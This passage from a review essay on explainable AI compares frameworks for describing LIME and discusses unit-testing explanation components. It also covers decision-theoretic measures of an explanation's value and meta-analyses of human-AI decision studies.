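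| FaithLM | Text, tested by intervention | A recipient's question | Which operation produced each reason and which one tested it | Whether the recipient understands |

GFGE records more about the order of operations and the origin of claims, but it was designed to. A comparison based on the stages of a system's life would favour the roadmap, since GFGE has no separate place for them. Zhong compares only what each published framework requires its users to specify, and accepts that the other two could be extended to include what GFGE records.

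### What a complete record can't establish

Zhong coded all the methods alone, in a single pass, and chose the three boundary cases for their variety. Several of the other worked examples are methods that Zhong helped develop. Nobody has yet shown that independent coders would assign the same roles.

Coders seem likely to disagree. LIME, for instance, runs an algorithm that divides an image into patches before explaining it. Zhong classifies LIME's conversion of inputs into a readable form as data interpretation, but another coder could reasonably call this step post hoc analysis, because it is done only to produce the explanation. Zhong proposes a suitable test, in which at least two people use fixed rules to code unfamiliar methods selected by a stated procedure, then report how often they agree on each role.

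Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. An analyst could correctly record every setting of a LIME explanation whose linear model approximates the original poorly. Whether a record is complete also depends on what the designer decides a question requires, because GFGE has no independent standard for this. A bank that requires little evidence can easily produce complete records of poor explanations. Zhong states that fitting the framework doesn't establish correctness, faithfulness, understanding or usefulness, all of which need separate tests.

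### LIME in four frameworks

Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier is 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME's explanation of one decision highlights words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism group.

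To produce such an explanation, LIME represents the post as a list of the words it contains, whatever features the classifier uses internally, and makes its altered copies by deleting random words. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight

π = exp(−D²/σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

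L is the weighted sum of squared differences between g and the classifier f. Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with a regression technique called Lasso and then fits their weights. Finally, it displays the words in a chart, coloured by the class they support.

The four frameworks divide these steps differently.

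| Step in LIME | Four-part scheme | Removal choices | Function approximation | GFGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the input as words or patches | Not separated | Fixed before the three choices | A mismatch between the inputs of f and g | Data interpretation |
| Remove some and query the model | Target inference | Removal and behaviour | Neighbourhood | Post hoc analysis and output interpretation |
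| Weight copies by distance | Target inference | Summary | Neighbourhood | Post hoc analysis |
| Fit a few weights | Explainee and explainer models | Summary | Model class and loss | Post hoc analysis |
| Draw the chart | A second teaching problem | Left out | Left out | Aggregation |

When an engineer increases σ in LIME so that distant copies count for more, each framework describes the change differently. Yang and colleagues define LIME's target as the decision boundary near the input, so for them the change alters what the recipient is meant to learn. According to *Explaining by Removing*, only the summary changes, while the removal and the behaviour stay the same. For Han and colleagues, the explanation now has to be accurate in a different neighbourhood. In GFGE, the engineer updates an assumption in the record, and the roles and arrows stay the same. These descriptions are compatible,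 but they would lead researchers to different conclusions about whether two experiments with different values of σ tested the same thing.

| Framework | Question it answers | Difference it exposes | Difference it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part scheme | What should the recipient conclude, and how? | LIME assumes a reader who can use weights, while a soft decision tree assumes one who can follow branches | How the method removes features |
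| Removal choices | What does it mean for a feature to be missing? | LIME greys out patches in images but draws replacement values for tables | How people read the result |
| Function approximation | Where does the simple model have to be accurate? | LIME and KernelSHAP weight altered copies differently | LIME's separate removal rules for images and tables |
| GFGE | Where does each claim come from? | A rule may belong to the model or only to a surrogate | LIME and KernelSHAP have almost the same roles |

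Each framework can omit a difference that another one includes. Han and colleagues write removal in LIME as multiplication by zero, which cannot represent the replacement values LIME uses on tabular data. *Explaining by Removing* treats the image and tabular versions of LIME as separate methods. In its classification, the image version removes features in the same way as Occlusion and RISE, explains the same model behaviour, and differs from them only in how it summarises the results.

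The frameworks also disagree about what LIME explains. Yang and colleagues say it explains the nearby decision boundary, but that doesn't quite match the calculation when the classifier outputs probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a post a 99% probability of being about atheism, and deleting a few words never lowers this below 80%. All the altered copies are on the same side of the boundary, but LIME still returns weights because it fits the probabilities themselves. It would be more accurate to say that LIME explains the model's outputs near the input.

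Han and colleagues also object to LIME's procedure. They say that a surrogate with yes-or-no inputs can't truly approximate a model with continuous inputs. They add that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't test the surrogate on altered copies held back from the fitting, so it may fit a small set of copies too closely. An analyst could still fill in every field of a GFGE record despite these problems.

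### Does the audience change the evidence?

The sharpest conflict is over the audience. In GFGE, the audience affects only aggregation. An engineer and an applicant who ask the same question in the same context may receive explanations that differ in what they include and how they are worded, but both explanations must draw on the same evidence.

Other authors give the audience a larger role. Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the details or reasons in an explanation depend completely on its audience. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats an explanation method as an instrument that designers should choose to suit the topic, the stakeholder and the stakeholder's goal.

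Much of this is compatible with GFGE, because different people usually ask different questions. The roadmap, for example, connects people to methods through their questions. An engineer might ask which features a model relies on overall, while an applicant asks what she could change, and GFGE would collect different evidence for each. A recipient's reply can also lead to new evidence. If the applicant says she can't increase her income, the context changes and the search runs again.

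The conflict remains when two people ask the same question in the same context. Yang and colleagues recommend separate explainee models for groups such as AI engineers and clinicians. In LIME, the explainer chooses the surrogate's weights, so a different explainee model could produce a different surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest setting K, the maximum number of words, as high as the user can handle, although they kept it constant within each experiment. They add that machine learning practitioners may understand a small Bayesian network, while laypeople may prefer a few weighted features.

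Changing K can do more than shorten the list. Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism when it contains both "Posting" and "Host", 0.6 with only "Posting", 0.5 with only "Host" and 0.2 with neither. If D is the number of deleted words and σ is set so that a copy missing one word counts half as much as the original, a copy missing both counts one-sixteenth as much.

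If K is 2, a linear model with a constant term fits all four outputs exactly, with weights of 0.4 for "Posting" and 0.3 for "Host". If K is 1, LIME keeps "Posting" and fits the model again. The weighted average output is 0.80 with "Posting" and 0.47 without it, so the word's weight falls to 0.33. A reader who can handle only one word therefore gets a different weight for it. If the bank or its analyst instead kept the two-word model and hid "Host" in the chart, the weight for "Posting" would stay at 0.4.

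GFGE assigns the new fit to post hoc analysis, which isn't supposed to depend on the audience. An analyst could avoid the conflict by treating the word limit as part of the question or context. But almost any effect of the audience could be reclassified this way, so the rule that post hoc analysis can't depend on the audience would exclude very little.

A better solution is to fit the surrogate for every reasonable value of K, record all the results, and choose among them during aggregation. This is practical for LIME because only a few values are worth trying. The analyst would still have to predict which version a particular reader will understand, which the four-part scheme specifies how to do through its explainee model but GFGE doesn't.

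GFGE's rule seems too strict as a description of how explanation methods work, but it could be useful for auditing. A regulator could require a bank's letters to applicants and its internal reports to draw on the same records when they answer the same question. For a LIME explanation, those records would have to include the chosen K, which limits how many features are listed, and the weights at other values of K. The regulator could then check whether the bank chose K to help readers or to keep an embarrassing feature off the list.

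## Testing the parts separately and recombining them

A bank has to test an explanation with people to find out whether applicants understand it, even if it has a complete record of how it produced the explanation. A change to the target, the form or the intended reader could make the old results useless. Yang and colleagues argue that decomposition avoids most of the repeated work, because developers can validate each part once and then combine validated parts into new methods without testing every combination. They say this would bring "an exponential decrease in development time".

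### A test for each part

The idea comes from software engineering, where a unit test runs one function and checks that it gives the right result. Yang and colleagues accept that XAI will rarely allow such strict control, but they want developers to set similar standards in advance, such as users catching 95% of an AI's mistakes.

To test target inferences, researchers would combine several targets with several explanations and check whether the targets stay in the same order from easiest to hardest. In the paper's example, the targets are a classifier's labels for three images, and the explanations are sets of two, three or four example images. If people always do worst on the same image, the targets count as independent of those explanations. If the order changes, developers have to treat each pairing of target and explanation as one unit. The example images can be arbitrary, so this test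 doesn't need an explainee model.

The test for an explanation's form is how easily people can process it. Lage and colleagues came closest to running this test with their rule sets, and their results suggest that such findings can carry over between settings. Of 21 effects that were significant in either the food or the medicine setting, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. But the rules in the two settings had the same logical structure and differed only in wording, so this was an easy transfer. The right complexity also depends on the target and the reader, so this test is only partly separate from the others.

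An explainee model passes its test if it predicts how people respond to both good and bad explanations. The 2021 image experiment included both kinds, but its explainee model passed only half the test because its scores didn't predict people's answers when the classifier was wrong. Yang, Vong and colleagues still describe their explainer as well calibrated to human users, which seems too generous.

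The explainer model supposedly needs no separate validation, because the teaching equation calculates its choices from the other parts, the pool of candidates and the prior, but Yang and colleagues propose no separate test for the pool or the prior. The equation also doesn't guarantee that a program will find a good explanation. Folke and colleagues drew 200 candidate sets of example images for each trial and used the first one that gave the modelled recipient more than an 80% chance of reaching the target. In one of the 90 trials, no set met this threshold. Even a perfect explainee model wouldn't have prevented this, so the search needs its own test, which needn't involve people.

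### What a stable ranking can hide

Folke and colleagues' results also show a weakness in the test for targets. With or without explanations, people predicted the classifier's correct answers much better than its errors, so these two targets would pass the ranking test. But the example images improved people's predictions of errors and worsened their predictions of correct answers. A developer who tested the images only on errors would wrongly expect them to help with correct answers too.

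The ranking test compares how difficult the targets are, but a developer who wants to reuse an explanation needs to know whether its benefit stays the same. Müller reports another case where it doesn't. Saliency maps helped people judge biased models more realistically when the models relied on spurious correlations, but not when the fault came from labelling errors.

Explanations can also interfere with each other. In a study by Folke and colleagues, saliency maps and examples each increased fidelity for natural adversarial images when shown separately. If these effects had added up on the log-odds scale used in the study, people who saw both would have reached a fidelity of 60%. They reached 47%, slightly less than people who saw only saliency maps, the more effective of the two.

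### Counting the tests

A developer with four targets, four forms of explanation and four explainee models can combine them into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible systems. If the parts are independent, the developer needs only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 tests, 81% fewer than testing every system.

If the effect of one part depends on which other part it is combined with, the developer has to test pairs. The three parts form three pairs with 16 combinations each, so this takes 48 tests and the saving falls to 25%. If all three parts interact, the developer has to test all 64 systems.

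| Options for each part | Whole systems | Single-part tests | Pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 300 |

Even if the parts don't interact, it is wrong to call the reduction in tests "exponential". The number of systems grows exponentially with the number of parts, but this scheme always has three. As developers add options for each part, the number of systems grows with the cube of the number of options, while the number of single-part tests grows linearly. With ten options for each part, developers would run 30 tests instead of 1,000, which would still be very useful.

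A developer could also cover all 48 pairs by testing 16 well-chosen systems, because each system contains three pairs. But if one of those systems did badly, the developer wouldn't know which pair was responsible.

The figure of 12 excludes the work of showing that the parts are independent. Checking the ranking of four targets across four explanations already involves 16 pairs. Most of the reduction in work would come later, when a fifth target would need one test instead of 16 new systems. Yang and colleagues say only that independence across many explanations makes a target more likely to behave similarly with an untested explanation.

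Many of the 64 systems may also be impossible to build. In methods that imitate a model, such as LIME and the soft decision tree, the explanation usually also serves as the explainee model's parameters. Replacing weights with a tree therefore also changes the reader, from one who adds up weights to one who follows branches. If each of the four forms comes with its own reader, only 16 systems remain, and separate testing can eliminate at most half of the tests.

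Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call the parts "semi-independent", recommend separate explainee models for groups such as engineers and clinicians, and say that a validated part won't suit every model, user or goal. They also note that researchers rarely evaluate individual parts, and so leave the validity of recombined methods to future work. The claimed saving is a prediction that depends on researchers validating the parts and finding few interactions, and so far there is little evidence for either.

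### Recombinations that researchers have built

Yang and colleagues suggest a new method, a soft decision tree fitted to the decision boundary near one input, but they didn't build it. A similar method, LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), had existed since 2018. According to *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), LORE explores the decision boundary around an input to decide which altered copies to use. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey that sorts LIME variants by the step they change, lists LORE among the methods that use a tree instead of a linear model.

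*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), short for "build LIME yourself", provides a toolkit for this kind of substitution. It divides local surrogate methods into three modules, which represent the input in readable terms, generate altered copies of it, and fit the simple model. Developers can choose an algorithm for each module.

*FAT Forensics* (2019) compares a linear surrogate with a tree on two moons, a standard artificial dataset. Near the chosen point, an almost vertical line would have approximated the boundary well, but the linear surrogate was tilted because of how the data were distributed. The tree followed the boundary more closely. This example shows that replacing a linear surrogate with a tree can make an explanation more faithful, but it does not show that people understand the tree better.

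*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) developed the idea further for image classifiers. In one example, a network gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME divided the photograph into 11 segments and gave the two most important ones weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the network's probability was 77%. Revealing the second raised it to just 81%, far less than a weight of 0.3 suggests. LIME's linear model has to give a segment the same effect whatever else is visible. LIMEtree instead uses a tree, which can vary a segment's effect depending on which other segments are visible. A single tree can also explain several classes, and under certain conditions it matches the network perfectly.

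The linear model caused only part of the problem in this example. LIME hides a segment by filling it with its average colour, which can leave the outlines of objects visible. When Sokol and Flach filled the hidden segments with black instead, the network's top two predictions were Siberian husky and chihuahua. A developer who replaced only the linear model would still be explaining the network's response to badly hidden segments.

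Sokol and colleagues describe a similar problem with tabular data. LIME sorts a feature such as income into bands, then records only whether each altered copy falls in the applicant's own band, which helps keep the explanation local. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) proposed generating the copies by finding the nearest point on the decision boundary and sampling around it. But Sokol and colleagues point out that its experiments compared this method with a version of LIME that had the bands turned off, so the new sampler's advantage may not carry over to the complete method.

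The bands also restrict the choice of sampler. If LIME selects a band before it queries the model, it must draw a random income from that band, so its explanations can change from one run to the next. Generating the copies first avoids this, but only works if the sampler produces copies that are close to the applicant and include both approvals and refusals. The modules can be swapped independently in software, but a good choice for one still depends on the others.

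Some projects change a single module. For example, *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) changes how the altered images are generated. Researchers therefore recombine parts of explanation methods quite often. But none of these projects appears to have started with parts that user studies had already validated, so they don't test the promised saving.

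### Must every test involve people?

Yang and colleagues write that "any unit test of an XAI component must be a user study", because the purpose of an explanation is to change what someone believes. Sokol and Vogt's *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) instead proposes using computed metrics to test the algorithms that extract information from a model, and user studies to test how a system presents and communicates that information. Developers would test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole system, and finally whether it meets users' needs. The results could go into a library of tested components.

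Testing the parts separately seems better than a user study for catching technical errors. If a bug reverses the sign of a SHAP value, a developer can find it by comparing the output with an exact calculation for a small model, while a user study might show only that people predicted badly. Participants also always see a particular explanation of a particular target, so a user study can't isolate a component as a software test does. And people may do well with an explanation that is false. Sokol and Vogt consider such an explanation dangerous, and they consider a correct explanation a waste of effort if it is ineffective.

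They are too optimistic about reusing results from user studies. They say that a new algorithm for finding counterfactuals would need only computed tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. But they warn that such results may not transfer to other uses. One algorithm might produce a counterfactual in which an applicant raises her income, while another produces one in which she changes five things at once. Both could be correct, but a user study of the first would provide little evidence about whether she could follow the second.

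Trees raise the same problem. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which drawings of decision trees misled people into thinking the top feature was the most important. Replacing LIME's weights with a tree could therefore make the explanation more faithful but also give readers a new false belief.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

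Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in real work, for example by having loan officers use them to look for errors in actual applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do using explanations written by other people. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence about a particular use, but experts' time is expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. These experiments suit general questions, such as which forms of explanation people understand best when they have little time.

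Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without testing the explanation on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy, for instance by showing that shallower trees help readers. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

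They also suggest a way to predict results for untested combinations. Researchers would fill in a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. An algorithm like those that recommend films could then look for hidden factors behind the results and estimate the missing cells. Unlike the count of 12 tests, this approach doesn't assume that tasks and methods are independent. But it needs many results from real applications to predict anything, and each result is expensive to obtain.

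### What the computed metrics measure

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the functionally grounded metrics for the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI). They considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. They combined similar metrics into 41 groups.

The review classifies each group along three dimensions. The first is the type of explanation, which can be feature attributions, concepts, examples, surrogates or text. The second is the quality being measured, such as brevity, plausibility to people, faithfulness, or stability when the input changes slightly. The third is how far the evaluator has to intervene.

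| What the evaluator needs | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| The model's outputs or internal activity | 13 |
| Altered inputs | 7 |
| An altered or retrained model | 6 |
| Special data or a model for which the right explanation is known | 2 |

Faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, receives the most attention. Eighteen groups measure it directly and 3 measure it partly, while another 12 measure plausibility. The most common approach, used in 119 sources, compares explanations with a known answer. When people create that answer by marking the important parts of an image, the metric may measure plausibility instead of faithfulness, because the model may have used the background.

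Dembinsky and colleagues also warn of circularity. Many counterfactual methods search for small, plausible changes, so scoring the methods on size and plausibility partly measures how well they optimised their own objective.

The metrics are hard to use for comparing recombined methods. Tests that remove the most important features apply to feature attributions and concepts, while tests that compare a simple model's outputs with the original's apply only to surrogates. If a developer replaces a list of scores with a tree, the old metric may not work for the new explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues judge that 15 of the 41 groups of metrics could work for all five types of explanation, but they found no published use for many of these combinations. They didn't run the metrics against each other, and few metrics have a threshold for a good score.

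### Which test reaches which part

The review excludes evaluation by people, which Dembinsky and colleagues state computed scores can't replace. The three levels of evaluation therefore provide different evidence about each part of the four-part scheme.

| Part | Computed metrics | People doing simplified tasks | People doing the real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target inference | Whether the explanation contains enough information to reach it | Whether people reach it | Whether it is the right target for the job |
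| Explanation | Its size and faithfulness | How quickly and accurately people read it | Whether it suits the users' expertise and available time |
| Explainee model | Whether the program runs as specified | Whether it predicts laypeople's answers | Whether it predicts the actual users' answers |
| Explainer model | Whether the search finds high-scoring explanations | Whether people do better with those explanations | Whether they still do better under working conditions |

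Computed metrics are least informative about the explainee model. A developer can check the model's code without recruiting anyone, but has to compare its predictions with people's answers to know whether it describes those people. If a bank replaces LIME's weights with a tree, it can use computed metrics to check whether the tree imitates the lending model more closely. The bank would still need to ask applicants which feature they think mattered most, because they might mistake the feature at the top of the tree for the main reason, and a modelled reader who follows every branch correctly will never make that mistake.

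## Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Applicants who read a tree correctly may still not make better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only insofar as it improves someone's decisions. They therefore want developers to specify a decision before testing whether an explanation helps with it.

### The decision task

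A decision task has four parts: the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, a utility function u(a, s) that scores each action in each state, and a prior that gives the probability of each state. The person doesn't know the true state when she chooses, but she may receive signals about it, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction or an explanation.

In Guo and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores ε, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease, because without a biopsy nobody finds out. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the doctor should order one when p is greater than ε, which Guo and colleagues set at 0.5. This utility function is crude because it gives missing a disease the same score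 as sparing a healthy patient a needless biopsy.

The threshold determines which changes in belief matter. An explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 10% to 30% has no value here, because she would skip the biopsy either way. One that raises it from 45% to 55% changes her decision. Yang and colleagues measure an explanation's effectiveness by how far it moves a belief towards the target, so they would rate the first explanation higher if both patients had the disease.

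Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this should never order a biopsy, and scores 0.50. Now suppose the X-rays divide patients into two equal groups, and 70% of patients in the first group have the disease but only 10% in the second. A doctor who reads the X-rays perfectly orders biopsies only for the first group. She averages 0.70 in that group and 0.50 in the other, or 0.60 overall. The X-rays therefore raise her average score by 0.10.

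### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues calculate such figures for an ideal reasoner, who knows how often every combination of signal and state occurs, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score with a signal V is

R_V = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]]

The inner average is the expected utility of one action given the signal, and the outer average covers all the signals she might receive. R_∅ is her score when she has only the prior. No other decision-maker with the same signals can have a higher expected score.

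Suppose the ideal reasoner already has the features X and the model's prediction Ŷ. If a method computes its explanation Z from those two, then

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: if someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the first can't be worth more than the second in any decision. Anyone who has the features and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the method, so all three together are worth no more than the first two. They are also worth no less, because a reasoner can ignore the explanation. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing if the ideal reasoner has all the model's inputs.

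This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that explanations can rule out some of the functions a model might be. Their recipient doesn't know the model, whereas the ideal reasoner already knows how everything she sees relates to the disease. The result doesn't cover a doctor who lacks some of the model's inputs. If the model uses a blood test she hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the test could give even an ideal reasoner new information.

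Real people can benefit from explanations because they don't use all the information in front of them. Jessica Hullman describes explanations as "unlocking" this information in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework. Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect reasoner. A misinformed doctor gets a blurred version of what the X-ray contains, and a heatmap might help her see it more clearly. A misoptimizing doctor has the right beliefs but chooses badly, and an explanation might help her judge whether to trust the model's prediction, for instance by letting her check whether the model relied on the regions she would have used.

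Either doctor needs some prior knowledge of how X-rays or predictions relate to disease. Someone without any can't judge the explanation, and can benefit only if it directly gives something like the probability that the prediction is correct.

### Three values

Suppose a misinformed doctor sorts X-rays into the correct risk group 75% of the time. Among the patients she considers high-risk, 55% have the disease, so she scores 0.55 for them and 0.50 for the rest, or 0.525 overall. With a heatmap, she sorts 90% of the X-rays correctly. The rate of disease in her high-risk group rises to 64%, and her overall score rises to 0.57. Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which would have the following values in this example.

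| Quantity | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal reasoner with the features, against one with only the prior | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal reasoner with the features, against one who sees only people's unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075 |
| Behavioural value | People with the explanation, against people without it | 0.57 − 0.525 = 0.045 |

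The heatmap therefore provides 60% of the improvement still available. Without the other two figures, a reader could not tell whether its gain of 0.045 was large or small.

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision task. A developer can calculate it before recruiting anyone, and if it is close to zero, no explanation of individual cases can be expected to help much. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues divide the theoretical value into an independent part, which the ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, and a contextual part, which the reasoner could gain only by also looking at the features. They divide the human-complementary value in the same way.

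Guo and colleagues tried this on hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart problems. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. Similar past cases had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations had far less than 0.12. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions added little to the prior. However, they inferred these decisions by applying rules to radiology reports, so no doctor made them directly.

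Human-complementary value can be misleading because it treats information as already used if an ideal reasoner could recover it from people's decisions. Suppose a doctor reads every X-ray perfectly but biopsies the wrong group, and so scores 0.30. An ideal reasoner who saw her decisions would reverse them and score 0.60, so the human-complementary value is zero, even though a good explanation could double her score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people can start below the baseline, and regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior would help them.

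The theoretical limit is also hard to estimate. Every X-ray is different, so an ideal reasoner who learned from a finite set of records could memorise the right answer for each one and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that performance does not drop on records they set aside. But people who see the original images may notice details lost in the grouping, and so could exceed the estimated limit. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the grouped signals, but participants in the two user studies they reanalyse saw the full texts.

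### Fake reviews and random highlighting

In the first of those studies, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to invent them. A linear classifier labeled 87% of the reviews correctly. Lai and Tan recruited 80 people for each condition, and each person judged 20 reviews.

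| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and randomly highlighted words | 69.3% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the behavioural value was 0.10 for heatmaps, 0.08 for examples and 0.07 for random heatmaps, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. People who saw only the classifier's answer had used about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

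Heatmaps that highlighted random words had about 70% of the effect of heatmaps that highlighted the important ones, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't come from learning which words mattered. People may have trusted the classifier more when its answer came with something that looked like a reason. Trusting it more would have helped because it was much more accurate than they were.

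A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose people follow the classifier on some reviews and do as well as unaided participants on the rest. To match the accuracies in the table, they would have to follow it on 30% of reviews when they see only its answer, 51% with a random heatmap and 60% with a real one. If the classifier had been right only 30% of the time, then at the same rates of following, adding a real heatmap would have lowered people's accuracy from about 45% to 38%. This is a simplification, because Lai and Tan found that people trusted correct answers somewhat more than incorrect ones. But they found that people followed the classifier more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was poor.

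The accuracy statement also shows why we can't use independent value to rank explanations by usefulness. The same sentence appeared with every review, so its independent value was zero because it contained no information about any particular review. Yet the statement improved people's decisions more than any of the explanations did. Guo and colleagues note more generally that a summary of a model's reliability may help people use what they already know.

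### Predicting that explanations won't help

In the second study, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. They compared explanations written by experts, highlights of words supporting the model's top answer, highlights for both answers, and a system that switched between the two kinds of highlighting. Guo and colleagues estimate behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01. In nearly every case, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues conclude that their framework would have predicted the disappointing results before the study began.

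That conclusion seems too strong. By their own account, an explanation that contains nothing new can still help people use information in the text, so low independent value doesn't rule out a benefit. The accuracy statement in the fake review study had no independent value and still helped a great deal. They also made the "prediction" after the results were known. A better test would be to calculate the values for several planned studies and publish the predictions before running the studies.

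### Auditing a model's training data

Guo and colleagues also apply the framework to a decision about a model itself. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor sees a prompt and a model's continuation, and has to decide which kind of comments the model was trained on.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, described each feature in a sentence or two. Qwen3-14B also served as the auditor, so no people took part. It was given the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

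| Features shown | Behavioural value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

The theoretical value of the explanations stopped rising at three features, but the simulated auditor kept improving. The fourth and fifth features gave an ideal reasoner almost no new information, so they probably helped the auditor notice something that the first three already implied. Guo and colleagues suggest that training auditors could close more of the remaining gap.

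The prompts that gave features to the simulated auditor, Qwen3-14B, also told it to act as a security analyst, while the prompt without features didn't. The increase from one feature to five is more reliable because all those prompts used the same wording. Human auditors might not improve in the same way, since they could find five descriptions harder to combine than a language model does.

The proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner also does not apply to the audit. It assumes that anyone could compute the explanation from the features and the prediction, which requires knowing which model is running. In an audit, the model's identity is the unknown state. Two models could write the same continuation with different internal activity, and even an ideal reasoner could then use a description of that activity to tell which one she was looking at. The theoretical case for explaining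 internal components is therefore stronger in audits than in decisions about patients or reviews.

### Meta-analyses of AI-assisted decisions

The evidence from other studies is mostly discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite it but incorrectly describe it as covering "370 studies". The meta-analysis measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

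People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made little difference to either comparison.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Compared with the better of people and AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and to whether people or the AI are better at it. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people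 were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

This comparison is mostly between different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Explanations could help decisions in some experiments and harm them in others without affecting the average. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

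In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) made a more direct comparison, using only studies in which one group saw the AI's answer with an explanation and a separate group saw it without one. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest risk.

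The type of explanation didn't make a significant difference either. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag proposes that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the explanation's type. These data don't test that proposal, but it is plausible, since a counterfactual that tells a loan applicant what to change may be of little use to someone sorting reviews.

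Participants in most of these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case. The effect of explanations, measured against the better of people alone and AI alone, was −0.31 without this feedback and 0.30 with it, although the interval for the second estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

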